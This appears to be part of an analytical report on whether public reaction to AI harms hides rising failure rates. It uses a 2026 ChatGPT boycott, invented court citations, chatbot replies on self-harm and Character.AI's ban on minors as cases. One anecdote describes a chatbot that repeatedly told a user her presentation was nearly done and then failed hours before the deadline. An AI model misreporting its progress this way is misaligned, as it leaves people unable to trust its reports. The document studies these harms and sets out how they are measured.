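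After Cruise's suspension, driverless miles fell from 36% of California's test mileage in the year to November 2023 to 12% in the following year. A safety driver can prevent some crashes that the software would have caused, so a lower crash rate per test mile in 2024 could mean only that more of the cars had a human ready to take over. Waymo's pause may have a similar effect on freeways, where the company can continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

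The remedy is to compare only miles driven on the same type of road, and to keep driverless miles separate from other miles. The California DMV's new mileage rules require the total miles each vehicle drives in autonomous mode, but not a breakdown by type of road. The reports are also quarterly, and Waymo's restriction began 41 days into a 92-day quarter, so the total for the last three months of 2026 will combine driving from before and after the change. Researchers will have to ask Waymo for the mileage to find out whether its cars became safer on city streets that autumn.

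## How AI users react to bad publicity: ChatGPT removals and invented court citations

Regulators and operators took the driverless cars off California's roads, so those incidents are weak evidence of what users do when they can choose. Chatbots are a better test because anyone can stop using one in seconds. A boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 provides a daily record of users' reactions. Court filings cover a longer period. Since 2023, lawyers have had repeated public warnings that chatbots invent legal cases, and a public register lists the proceedings in which courts caught someone relying on invented cases.

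### A weekend of ChatGPT removals

On Friday 27 February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that some social media users began urging people to delete ChatGPT.

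Kara Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower that Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday (a 295% increase). From Saturday to Tuesday, removals averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. The number of people using the app changed much less.

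| ChatGPT app in the US | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Removals, compared with the day before | +295% | not given |
| Downloads, compared with the day before | −13% | −5% |
| Daily users, compared with the day before | −13% | −5% |
| Daily users, compared with the week before | not given | −2% |

The two daily falls in users, of 13% and 5%, compound to about 17%. But they came at a weekend, when people who use ChatGPT for work probably open it less. Compared with the week before, users fell by only 2%, while visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 17%. Lee dates both weekly comparisons to 23 February, a Monday, so some of the drop in visits may be the usual difference between a working day and a Sunday.

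These figures limit how large a rise in ChatGPT's failure rate the boycott could have hidden. If exposure fell by 2% and people reported the same share of failures, a rise of about 2% in the failure rate would have brought the incident count back to its old level. If exposure fell by 17%, the failure rate could have risen by about 20% before the count passed its old level. In either case, a doubling of the failure rate would have noticeably raised the count.

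### Why removals overstate the loss of users

A large jump in daily removals can mean losing only a small share of users. Suppose an app has 50 million users, and 50,000 of them (0.1%) remove it on a normal day. If removals jump by 295%, 197,500 people remove it that day, but the extra 147,500 are only about 0.3% of users. If removals stay at three times their normal level for four days, the app loses an extra 400,000 people, or 0.8%. Sensor Tower's post gives percentages rather than numbers of removals, so the actual loss could be larger or smaller than in this example.

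Some people who delete an app had already stopped opening it, and others keep using the website or reinstall the app later. Removal counts can also leave out people who lose interest in a chatbot and stop using it without deleting the app.

The number of people who joined the boycott is uncertain too. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* reported 2.5 million pledges, less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. The organisers' total combined website pledges, social media shares and app data, so it may have counted some people twice and included others who shared a post but kept using ChatGPT. Paying customers might matter more to OpenAI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* put their number at roughly 50 million, so even if every pledge came from a subscriber who then cancelled, OpenAI would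 have lost 5% of them.

The OECD's monitor, which sorts news stories automatically, also listed the boycott as an AI incident or hazard because it concerned military use of AI, according to OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). The boycott therefore added an entry to the monitor while slightly reducing the use of one product.

### Switching from one chatbot to another

Many people who left ChatGPT seem to have switched to Claude. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, doubling in two days. Its daily users rose about 27% over three days, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

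These increases are large relative to Claude's audience but small relative to ChatGPT's mobile audience, which was 60 times as large. Even if every new Claude user had left ChatGPT, a 27% increase in Claude's audience would have reduced ChatGPT's by less than half a percent.

Switching is easy partly because many people already use several chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center shortly before the boycott. They found that 44% used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. Those shares add up to 116%, and 49% of adults used at least one chatbot, so the average user used about 2.4. Many people who deleted ChatGPT would have had another chatbot on their phone.

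People who switch from ChatGPT to another chatbot are still exposed to AI failures. If a million conversations a month move to a chatbot that fails equally often, the first company's incident count falls, the second's rises, and the total stays the same. An analyst comparing the two companies' counts might wrongly conclude that the first chatbot had become safer and the second more dangerous. Switching can therefore hide failures in a single product's count, but it changes the total only if one product is more dangerous than the other.

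### ChatGPT's users in the following months

Claude's gain lasted at least into the spring. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed American adults three times in March and April, and found that 3.0%, then 4.4%, then 4.3% had used Claude in the past week. Claude was the only AI service with a statistically significant upward trend, though only barely (p = 0.0448, one-sided). All three surveys came after the boycott began, so they don't measure how many people switched in the first days.

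Before the boycott, ChatGPT's web traffic had already fallen for two months in late 2025 and was still below its October peak in January, while Gemini gained (Fortune, 2026). Competition could therefore explain part of any decline that spring. But in June, TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reported Sensor Tower's finding that ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly users faster than any app before it. Any loss from the boycott was small compared with that growth, though the worldwide figure could hide a lasting loss in the United States.

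The boycott was a moral and political protest against OpenAI's work with the military. Some supporters also objected to a $25 million donation by the company's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Donald Trump. They were not afraid that ChatGPT would harm them. People who are afraid may behave differently. A parent who reads that a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide might forbid all chatbots instead of choosing another. Someone who reads about bad medical advice might keep the app but stop asking it about symptoms, which would reduce exposure to that harm but would not be reflected in removal counts. The boycott shows that chatbot users can react within a day, but not how many would leave because of a dangerous failure.

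### Rising use despite a poor opinion of AI

Most Americans who dislike where AI is heading have not given it up. Gottfried and colleagues found that chatbot use among adults rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though 40% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive effect. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic (48%) but also the most likely to use chatbots (66%).

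In 2024, pollsters asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which includes anyone who tried one once and gave up. In 2026, they asked whether people ever use one. The newer wording seems narrower, so the true increase may have been larger than 16 points.

Public opinion of AI has worsened. A Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026 found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to the polling firm SSRS. Use might have grown faster if people had thought better of AI. But when exposure is growing this quickly, a modest reaction to news of AI harms only slows the growth.

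People also put up with failures they experience themselves. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Errors, even serious ones, did not much change how people used chatbots if they felt AI made them more capable. A medical student who received a wrong figure in investment advice explained, "It isn't supposed to be reliable." A business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot.

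The study recruited people who used AI every day, so it left out anyone who had quit after a bad experience. Several of the researchers also worked for Google, which makes Gemini. The interviews are good evidence that committed users tolerate errors, but they can't show how common this is or how people react to harms they only read about.

Some people are reportedly cutting back on AI. *Has the AI novelty worn off?* (Nield, 2026) covered a survey by the publisher Future under a headline about a 31% fall in heavy daily use over the past year. Another headline for the same article used 31% for the share of people who were "ditching AI" for human interaction, which is a different quantity. The concerns the article mentions, privacy and over-dependence, are not reactions to a particular failure. A fall in heavy use would still matter, because Pew's 49% counts people rather than conversations.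 If the most active users became less active, exposure could fall even while the number of users rose.

### Invented citations after *Mata v. Avianca*

In June 2023, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, where lawyers had cited cases that ChatGPT made up. The story spread widely. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had hoped the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but now considered that hope naive.

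By then, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, had started a register of court decisions about hallucinated material, which is false content generated by AI, such as a nonexistent case. A decision normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that someone relied on such material, although Charlotin includes some cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The register therefore omits invented citations that nobody caught or that a judge noticed but did not write about.

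| Date | Decisions in the register | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | |
| 6 May 2026 | 1,398 | 5.4 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The December total comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which also reports that courts wrote about 90% of those decisions in 2025. The May figure comes from the register itself, whose newest decision at the time was dated 6 May. The last two come from Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

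Many of the people in the register represented themselves and may never have heard of *Mata*. Lawyers are more likely to have heard of it, and they risk fines and suspension. Yet Vaquill AI counted four American decisions involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. In Canada, a separate search reported in a Law360 Canada article found seven decisions about fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026.

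Getting caught did not always stop people from citing invented cases. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which the other side's lawyers discovered that a brief cited six non-existent cases. The side that filed it admitted "a serious error" in its reply, but cited more non-existent cases there. The papers in that appeal eventually contained 23 fake citations.

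### More use of AI in court

The number of invented citations in the register depends on how many filings people write with AI, how often those filings contain invented citations, and how often courts catch and discuss them. The evidence on the first factor is strong. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, the documents that begin lawsuits. The share with AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before AI use became widespread, so false alarms can explain little of the increase.

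More people are also suing without a lawyer. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that these plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 federal civil cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 afterwards, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell slightly. Complaints that looked AI-written contained more citations than others and came more often from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample. It is hard to deter newcomers through publicity because each new group may not know what happened to the last. Neither study proves that AI caused the increase, but in both, the share of people representing themselves had been stable for years before it rose.

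Greater use of AI could plausibly account for most of the increase on its own. The annual number of decisions involving American lawyers rose about ninetyfold between 2023 and 2026, and the share of complaints with AI text rose eighteenfold. If lawyers' use of AI grew at that pace, the other two factors together would have to account for a further fivefold rise. The fivefold figure is only a rough guide, because the count of decisions started from just four cases and lawyers may have adopted AI faster or slower than the people who wrote the sampled complaints.

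Clio, which sells software to lawyers, compares more than 955 recorded American cases of invented citations with about 40 million lawsuits since the start of 2023, or roughly one in 41,000, in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. This is a reasonable measure of how often the problem surfaces in litigation as a whole, but it is not a failure rate for AI, because the 40 million include lawsuits in which nobody used AI and the 955 include only invented citations that someone caught.

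### More errors per filing

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson measured how often chatbots invent citations before anyone checks them (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026). They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, then checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. The requested documents resembled filings that had got people into trouble, so these rates may not be typical of legal work.

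Newer models also put more citations in each document, which gives them more chances to go wrong. If each of n citations has a probability p of being invented, and the errors are independent:

**chance of at least one invented citation = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

| Model | Invented citations | Chance with 10 citations | Chance with 20 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 94% | over 99% |
| Best GPT-4o | 1.23% | 12% | 22% |
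| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 49% | 74% |

Real errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower these chances. But the table shows why a small error rate per citation can still leave many filings with at least one error, and why longer citation lists can offset part of a model's improvement.

The timing does not fit the idea that worse models caused the growth in the register. Between 2023 and 2024 the error rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level, yet decisions involving American lawyers rose from four to 14. In 2025 those decisions rose fifteenfold, far more than the fivefold gap in error rate between the best GPT-4o model and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 arrived too late to affect most of that year's filings. The experiment tested free models, but the register also includes cases involving tools sold to lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article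 that found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

An invented citation reaches a court only if the person filing the document fails to check it. Publicity could therefore reduce the number that reach judges without reducing AI use, if lawyers who read about *Mata* start looking up every case. The courts would benefit, and this would not be masking, because exposure would be unchanged. But chatbots would still invent as many citations as before, so someone who used the register to judge the models would wrongly conclude that they had improved. There is plenty of evidence that some lawyers still don't check. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026, three years after *Mata*, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

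### Judges and opponents who check harder

Lawyers now have good reason to check their opponents' filings for invented citations, since finding one can embarrass the opponent and lead to a fine. A judge who has seen one is also likely to be suspicious of the next odd-looking case. The register itself attracts reports too. Charlotin, who finds cases partly through referrals, told Robert that he gave four or five interviews a week in its first six months. This resembles the stimulated reporting that followed the rosiglitazone scare, but nobody has measured how much of the register's growth it explains. Measuring that would require knowing how many invented citations courts missed each year.

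Invented references in scientific papers can be counted without relying on readers to notice them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in non-existent ones after AI writing tools became common, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. More watchful readers cannot explain this rise, because the study checked every year's papers with the same method. This makes it more likely that much of the rise in invented court citations is real too, although judges and opposing parties have stronger reasons than most peer reviewers to look up a citation.

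### The apparent decline in 2026

In November 2026, Robert reported that cases in the register were falling, from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 by then in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

Some of the decline comes from delay, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The register now lists 944 decisions from before 2026 (the total of 2,334 minus the four quarterly figures), but it listed only 712 at the end of December. It also lists 1,406 decisions from before April 2026, more than the 1,398 it held in total in early May. The counts for recent quarters will therefore probably rise.

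The May total can be used to estimate this correction. At the second quarter's pace, courts would have issued about 170 more of these decisions between 1 April and 6 May, so the register was missing roughly 180 on 6 May. If it was missing as many on 23 November, and most of those were recent, courts had issued about 4.6 a day since July, compared with 4.8 a day in the second quarter. Delays in recording decisions could explain nearly all of the decline since the spring.

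However, Charlotin also added decisions more slowly, going from 5.0 a day between May and October to 3.4 a day between October and late November. Delay in recording decisions does not explain that slowdown, unless he had less time to search. The number of decisions may well have fallen, but the quarterly figures probably exaggerate the fall.

A real fall in decisions could still have several causes. Models may invent fewer cases, as Charlotin believes, or people may be checking more carefully. Judges may also have stopped writing about a problem that no longer surprises them, or the errors may have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. A quick search can expose a case that doesn't exist, but someone has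 to read a real case to find that a quotation from it is false. If errors are shifting in that direction, a smaller share of them is being reported, and the register will show an improvement that courts are not experiencing.

Britain shows no sign of a decline. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of British cases had 76 entries on 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and reached 100 eight weeks later. Lee writes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that he had expected better technology to solve the problem by then. His tracker includes suspected cases and grows in batches as he writes them up, so its recent pace is a poor guide to how many people are filing invented citations. The newest model Liu and colleagues tested was from late 2025, so their experiment can't show whether the technology has improved since.

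## Chatbots and self-harm: estimating harm per conversation

An opponent can check a lawyer's invented citation because it appears in a public document, but conversations with chatbots about suicide are private, so public records include very few of the chatbots' bad responses. Mengesha and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the failure rate from company statistics. Their estimate covers the United States in 2024 and 2025, when families' lawsuits over teenagers' deaths made the news. If bad publicity keeps people away from chatbots, vulnerable users and their parents had more reason than most to react.

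### Deaths and lawsuits

Character.AI runs an app in which people chat with AI characters, most of them created by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, alleging that her 14-year-old son had died by suicide as a result of long, intimate exchanges with its chatbots. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that her suit set off a wave of lawsuits. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, according to a CNN report cited by Mengesha and colleagues. A settlement does not establish whether a chatbot caused a death. Another family has made a similar allegation about ChatGPT, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

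In a Pew survey in June 2026, more Americans thought chatbots hurt people who turn to them for social and mental health support than thought they help (Yam 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). But Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey from October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, in which 35% of American adults under 50 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. Without an earlier figure for comparison, we can't tell whether some people had stopped using them this way.

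### From weekly users to undesired replies

Mengesha and colleagues first consider conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For each calendar year, they ask in how many of these the chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them. Exposure is the total number of these support-seeking conversations, and each bad response counts as a harm, whether or not the user is later injured.

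They found no source for either number, so they estimated both from other figures, starting with ChatGPT's weekly users. ChatGPT had 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. Roughly 18% were in the United States. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to about 60% over the two years, and they divided its American users by that share to estimate the total for all chatbots. For January 2024, this gives 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or about 34 million Americans a week. The estimate for December 2025 is 243 million.

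OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its more than 800 million weekly users. It also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, though some people are in more than one group. Mengesha and colleagues apply the suicide-related rate to users of every chatbot and count one conversation per person per week. This gives about 51,000 relevant conversations a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025, with totals of about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

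Finally, Mengesha and colleagues need the share of these conversations that go wrong. They assume a share of undesired replies for each default ChatGPT model, based on OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They give only yearly totals, so this table divides 2025 approximately, assuming that the number of users grew steadily.

| Period | Relevant conversations | Assumed share with undesired replies | Conversations with undesired replies |
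|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.5 million | 60% | 3.3 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.35 million |

For 2025 as a whole, the published totals are 12 million relevant conversations and 4 million with undesired replies. The failure rate therefore fell from 0.60 to 0.33 per conversation while the number of harms rose by two thirds. (The paper prints the change in the rate as 3/1.7 = 0.55, which is upside down, but 0.55 is about right.)

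On the same assumptions, there were roughly 300,000 conversations with undesired replies in January 2025, 650,000 in July and 125,000 in December. Monthly harm was therefore lower at the end of 2025 than at the start, even though there were three times as many relevant conversations. Someone comparing only the yearly totals would miss this reversal and conclude that harm was growing. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their method can't detect reversals of this kind.

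### How far the fall depends on OpenAI's tests

The 0.15% has no effect on the failure rate, because it multiplies both the harms and the conversations and so cancels out. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 depends only on the assumed share of undesired replies and on how much of each year's use came before and after a change of model.

The 60% figure is almost certainly too high for ordinary use. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Its tests also count as an error any reply that does not fully meet its standards, not only replies that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore more useful for comparing the years than for estimating the number of dangerous conversations.

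The evidence for the direction of the change is better. OpenAI estimates that its safeguards and improved model reduced the rate of undesired replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, close to the 60% cut implied by the assumed drop from 20% to 8%. However, when clinicians graded replies to difficult conversations, they found only 52% fewer undesired replies from the October 2025 model than from GPT-4o, an earlier default. Mengesha and colleagues assume a drop from 60% to 8%, an 87% cut. A 52% cut from 60% would leave 29% of replies undesired. Using that figure from August onwards would put the 2025 failure rate at about 0.43 instead of 0.33, so the rate would still fall, but by much less. Clinicians also don't always agree about what a good reply looks like, and their ratings matched in 71% to 77% of cases.

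The estimate also holds the failure rate at 60% for the first 19 months, partly because OpenAI gave no results for models before GPT-4o. It would therefore not reflect an update that made ChatGPT worse in the spring of 2025. It also applies ChatGPT's results to every other chatbot, including character apps, whose users are younger and whose bots tend to validate what people say, so it is of little use for judging the product in the Garcia case.

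### What the incident databases show

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor for cases that matched their question. The growth between the two years depends almost entirely on what counts as a case.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
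| AI Incident Database: entries about individuals | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

The wide range in the second row comes from two "composite" entries, which describe a pattern instead of a single event. One covers OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covers chatbot characters on several platforms that seem designed to promote harm. A language model read each entry and estimated how many harms it represented. So when OpenAI published a statistic about its users, the database's apparent harm count rose by thousands, although the conversations were already happening. Three more of the 12 entries report safety tests, in which nobody vulnerable was talking to the chatbot.

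Cases about individuals tripled in both databases. Estimated exposure also tripled, so the number of these cases per million relevant conversations stayed at 0.5 in the AI Incident Database and 0.25 in the OECD monitor. Stimulated reporting after the first lawsuits could explain why these rates did not drop in line with the fall from 0.60 to 0.33, since it could have cancelled out a real improvement. The databases also mostly record deaths and injuries, whereas the estimate counts replies. The counts are also too small to measure growth precisely. With two cases one year and six the next, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about half to a thirtyfold rise.

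### Which category fits masking

Mengesha and colleagues turn the trends in exposure and the failure rate into a verdict.

| | Failure rate falling | Failure rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

"Concentrating" also covers falling exposure with a flat failure rate, so it is the category for masking.

A rising failure rate in this category doesn't always mean anyone is at greater risk than before. Suppose an app has 100,000 heavy users, of whom 50 in every 10,000 have a harmful conversation each month, and 900,000 casual users, of whom 10 in every 10,000 do. That makes 1,400 people a month. If bad publicity drives away all the casual users, the number drops to 500, but the average rate rises from 14 to 50 per 10,000. Harm now looks more concentrated only because the lower-risk users left, while the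 heavy users' risk stayed the same.

Mengesha and colleagues classify self-harm as "Mitigating" because exposure rose and the failure rate fell. To show how sure they are, they assume that each harm total could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5. They then draw thousands of sets of possible values and classify each set. The failure rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. They count only the difference between the two, about 69%, as evidence for a trend and label the rest "Unclassifiable". The published weights are 58.6% for Mitigating, 9.8% for Escalating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and zero for Concentrating, since exposure rises in nearly every draw.

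These weights are less informative than they look. The factors of two and 1.5 are rough guesses. The computer also draws harm and exposure independently, even though the harm totals were the exposure totals multiplied by an assumed share. An error in the number of chatbot users would shift both totals in the same direction and leave the failure rate unchanged, so the method exaggerates this part of the uncertainty. But the weights leave out the possibility that 0.15% was the wrong figure for 2024.

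The way the method calculates weights also makes masking harder to detect. The written definitions classify falling exposure with a flat failure rate as Concentrating, but the calculation marks a draw as Unclassifiable if either trend is within about 5% of zero. If the best estimate is that the failure rate hasn't changed, it rises in as many draws as it falls, so the difference between the two counts is zero and the whole weight goes to Unclassifiable. Even if use fell by 40% and the failure rate rose by 25%, the method would put about 73% of the weight on Unclassifiable, given the same uncertainty as in the self-harm estimate. An agency that waited for a clear Concentrating result would probably miss most cases of masking.

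### Could the estimate detect vulnerable people staying away?

The estimate would be the same even if news of the deaths had led half of the people at risk to stop confiding in chatbots, because it applies one prevalence figure, published in October 2025, to both years.

Total use tripled, so avoidance would have reduced the number of relevant conversations only if it had cut the share of users having them from 0.15% to below 0.05%. Nothing suggests that such a large drop happened. But a drop to below 0.09% would reverse the finding that total harm increased, because 2025 would then have had fewer than 2.4 million conversations with undesired replies. The verdict would still be Mitigating. So Mengesha and colleagues are probably right that exposure rose, but their claim that harm rose too holds only if vulnerable people did not react much.

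Measuring prevalence every year would help somewhat, but OpenAI says that a system for detecting such rare conversations has to tolerate false positives. Suppose that 0.10% of users are at risk, and that the system detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. Measured prevalence would be 0.15%. If half of those at risk then left, it would fall only to 0.11%, a drop of about 27% rather than 50%. People who have read the news might also stay but express themselves less explicitly, which would lower the measured figure without lowering exposure. OpenAI also warns that its methods will change and that later figures may not be directly comparable with these.

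### Character.AI shuts out under-18s

Exposure to this kind of harm should fall most clearly at Character.AI, which decided to stop minors from chatting freely with its characters. The company announced the change on 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits. Under-18s could chat for two hours a day at first, then for less, and the ban was due to take full effect by 25 November, according to Fortune (2025). The company also introduced age checks. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories.

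As with Cruise's taxis, the company withdrew the product, so the ban is not evidence that teenagers or their parents had lost interest. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* suggests that many teenagers were still interested.

The public data don't show a fall in use of Character.AI. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the service had about 20 million monthly users, around 10% of them under 18. If minors visited as often as adults and all of them left, visits to the website should have fallen by about a tenth. Similarweb figures published by DemandSage show that visits instead rose from 185.5 million in October 2025 to 191.2 million in December and 194.4 million in January. These figures combine all ages and countries. They also include visits by teenagers who came to make videos, so they can't show whether minors'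 conversations with characters stopped.

Some of those conversations probably continued. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, a 2026 study of young people's use of Character.AI, notes that signing up with a false age is easy and that, anecdotally, young people still get in. The company's records would then show minors' chats ending while some of the same teenagers kept chatting as supposed adults, without the protections meant for minors. Dividing harms to minors by the recorded number of underage users would overestimate the failure rate, which is the opposite of masking. The teenagers who take the trouble to get around a ban may well be the most attached to their chatbots.

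It is unclear whether Character.AI's total use was rising or falling. DemandSage reports that monthly users peaked at 28 million in mid-2024 and had dropped to 20 million by 2026. Mengesha and colleagues cite another statistics site that gives 28 million for 2024 and 45 million for 2025. If the number of harmful conversations had stayed the same, the failure rate would have risen by 40% on the first set of figures (Concentrating) and fallen by 38% on the second (Mitigating).

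A fall in use would not necessarily be a reaction to the deaths, either. Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI, the Companion App That's Getting Sued* (2024) reports that Character AI downloads rose from about 1.1 million a month in the first half of 2024 to more than 4 million a month that summer, and takes this as a sign that many users are children. Use could therefore have dropped after Garcia sued in October because children had gone back to school. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* also describes users' bitter complaints about advertisements, usage limits and clumsy guardrails, and some users may have left for those reasons.

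Character.AI's own chat logs could answer many of these questions, but their future is uncertain. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that, according to state attorneys general, 2.1 million of its American accounts belong to people who gave an age under 18, a figure that may include inactive accounts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the minors' chats were due to be auctioned on 1 December, over the objections of 42 attorneys general.

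The company says it will close the platform unless a buyer keeps it running. New harms on Character.AI would then stop, but some users would presumably take the same conversations to another chatbot. Bankruptcy also normally pauses lawsuits against a company. Many of the OECD monitor's entries on chatbots and self-harm stem from lawsuits, so fewer past harms may become public.

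## When falling exposure hides a failure rate, and when it cannot

Public reaction hides a failure rate if the incident count stops following the rate, which happens when use falls far enough and reporting stays steady enough. The cases so far differ in how much use fell, how steady reporting stayed, and who reacted.

| Case | Who reacted | Exposure | Reported share | How anyone measured exposure |
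|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, American states, 2020 | Residents and state governments | Fell, then began to recover before deaths peaked in most states | Unknown | Google's movement data |
| Flu, Mexico City, 2009 | Residents and government | Fell during the closures | Steady testing rate | Television viewing |
| Smog, Los Angeles, 1989–97 | Families, especially with children | Zoo attendance fell 12–15% on alert days | Probably steady | Attendance at two attractions |
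| Rosiglitazone, from 2007 | Doctors, patients and regulators | Canadian use fell 70% by the end of 2010 | Rose sharply at first | Canadian pharmacy records |
| Cruise taxis, 2023 | Regulator and company | Driverless service stopped | Steady in official records | Reported test miles |
| ChatGPT boycott, 2026 | Some users | App users fell 2% in a week, website visits 17% | Unknown | Sensor Tower estimates |
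| Invented citations, 2023–26 | Judges and opposing lawyers | Rose | Probably rose | AI-text detector on a sample of complaints |
| Chatbots and self-harm, 2024–25 | Unknown | Roughly tripled | Possibly rose after lawsuits | Estimated from company statistics |
| Character.AI's ban on minors, 2025 | Company | Minors' chats officially ended | Unknown | No public figures by age |
| Deepfakes | Nobody able to withdraw them | Probably rose | Unknown | Popularity of software on GitHub |

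Mexico City and Los Angeles provide the clearest evidence of masking. In both cities, people at risk could cut their exposure within a day, and harms were recorded at a fairly steady rate. Springborn and colleagues report that testing for the new flu virus stayed at about 33%, and hospitals record severe asthma attacks with or without a smog alert.

None of the AI cases shows users' reactions hiding a worsening failure rate. Most users stayed when they could choose. Operators and regulators caused the large falls in exposure, and even Character.AI's ban on teens was partly a response to regulators' questions (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

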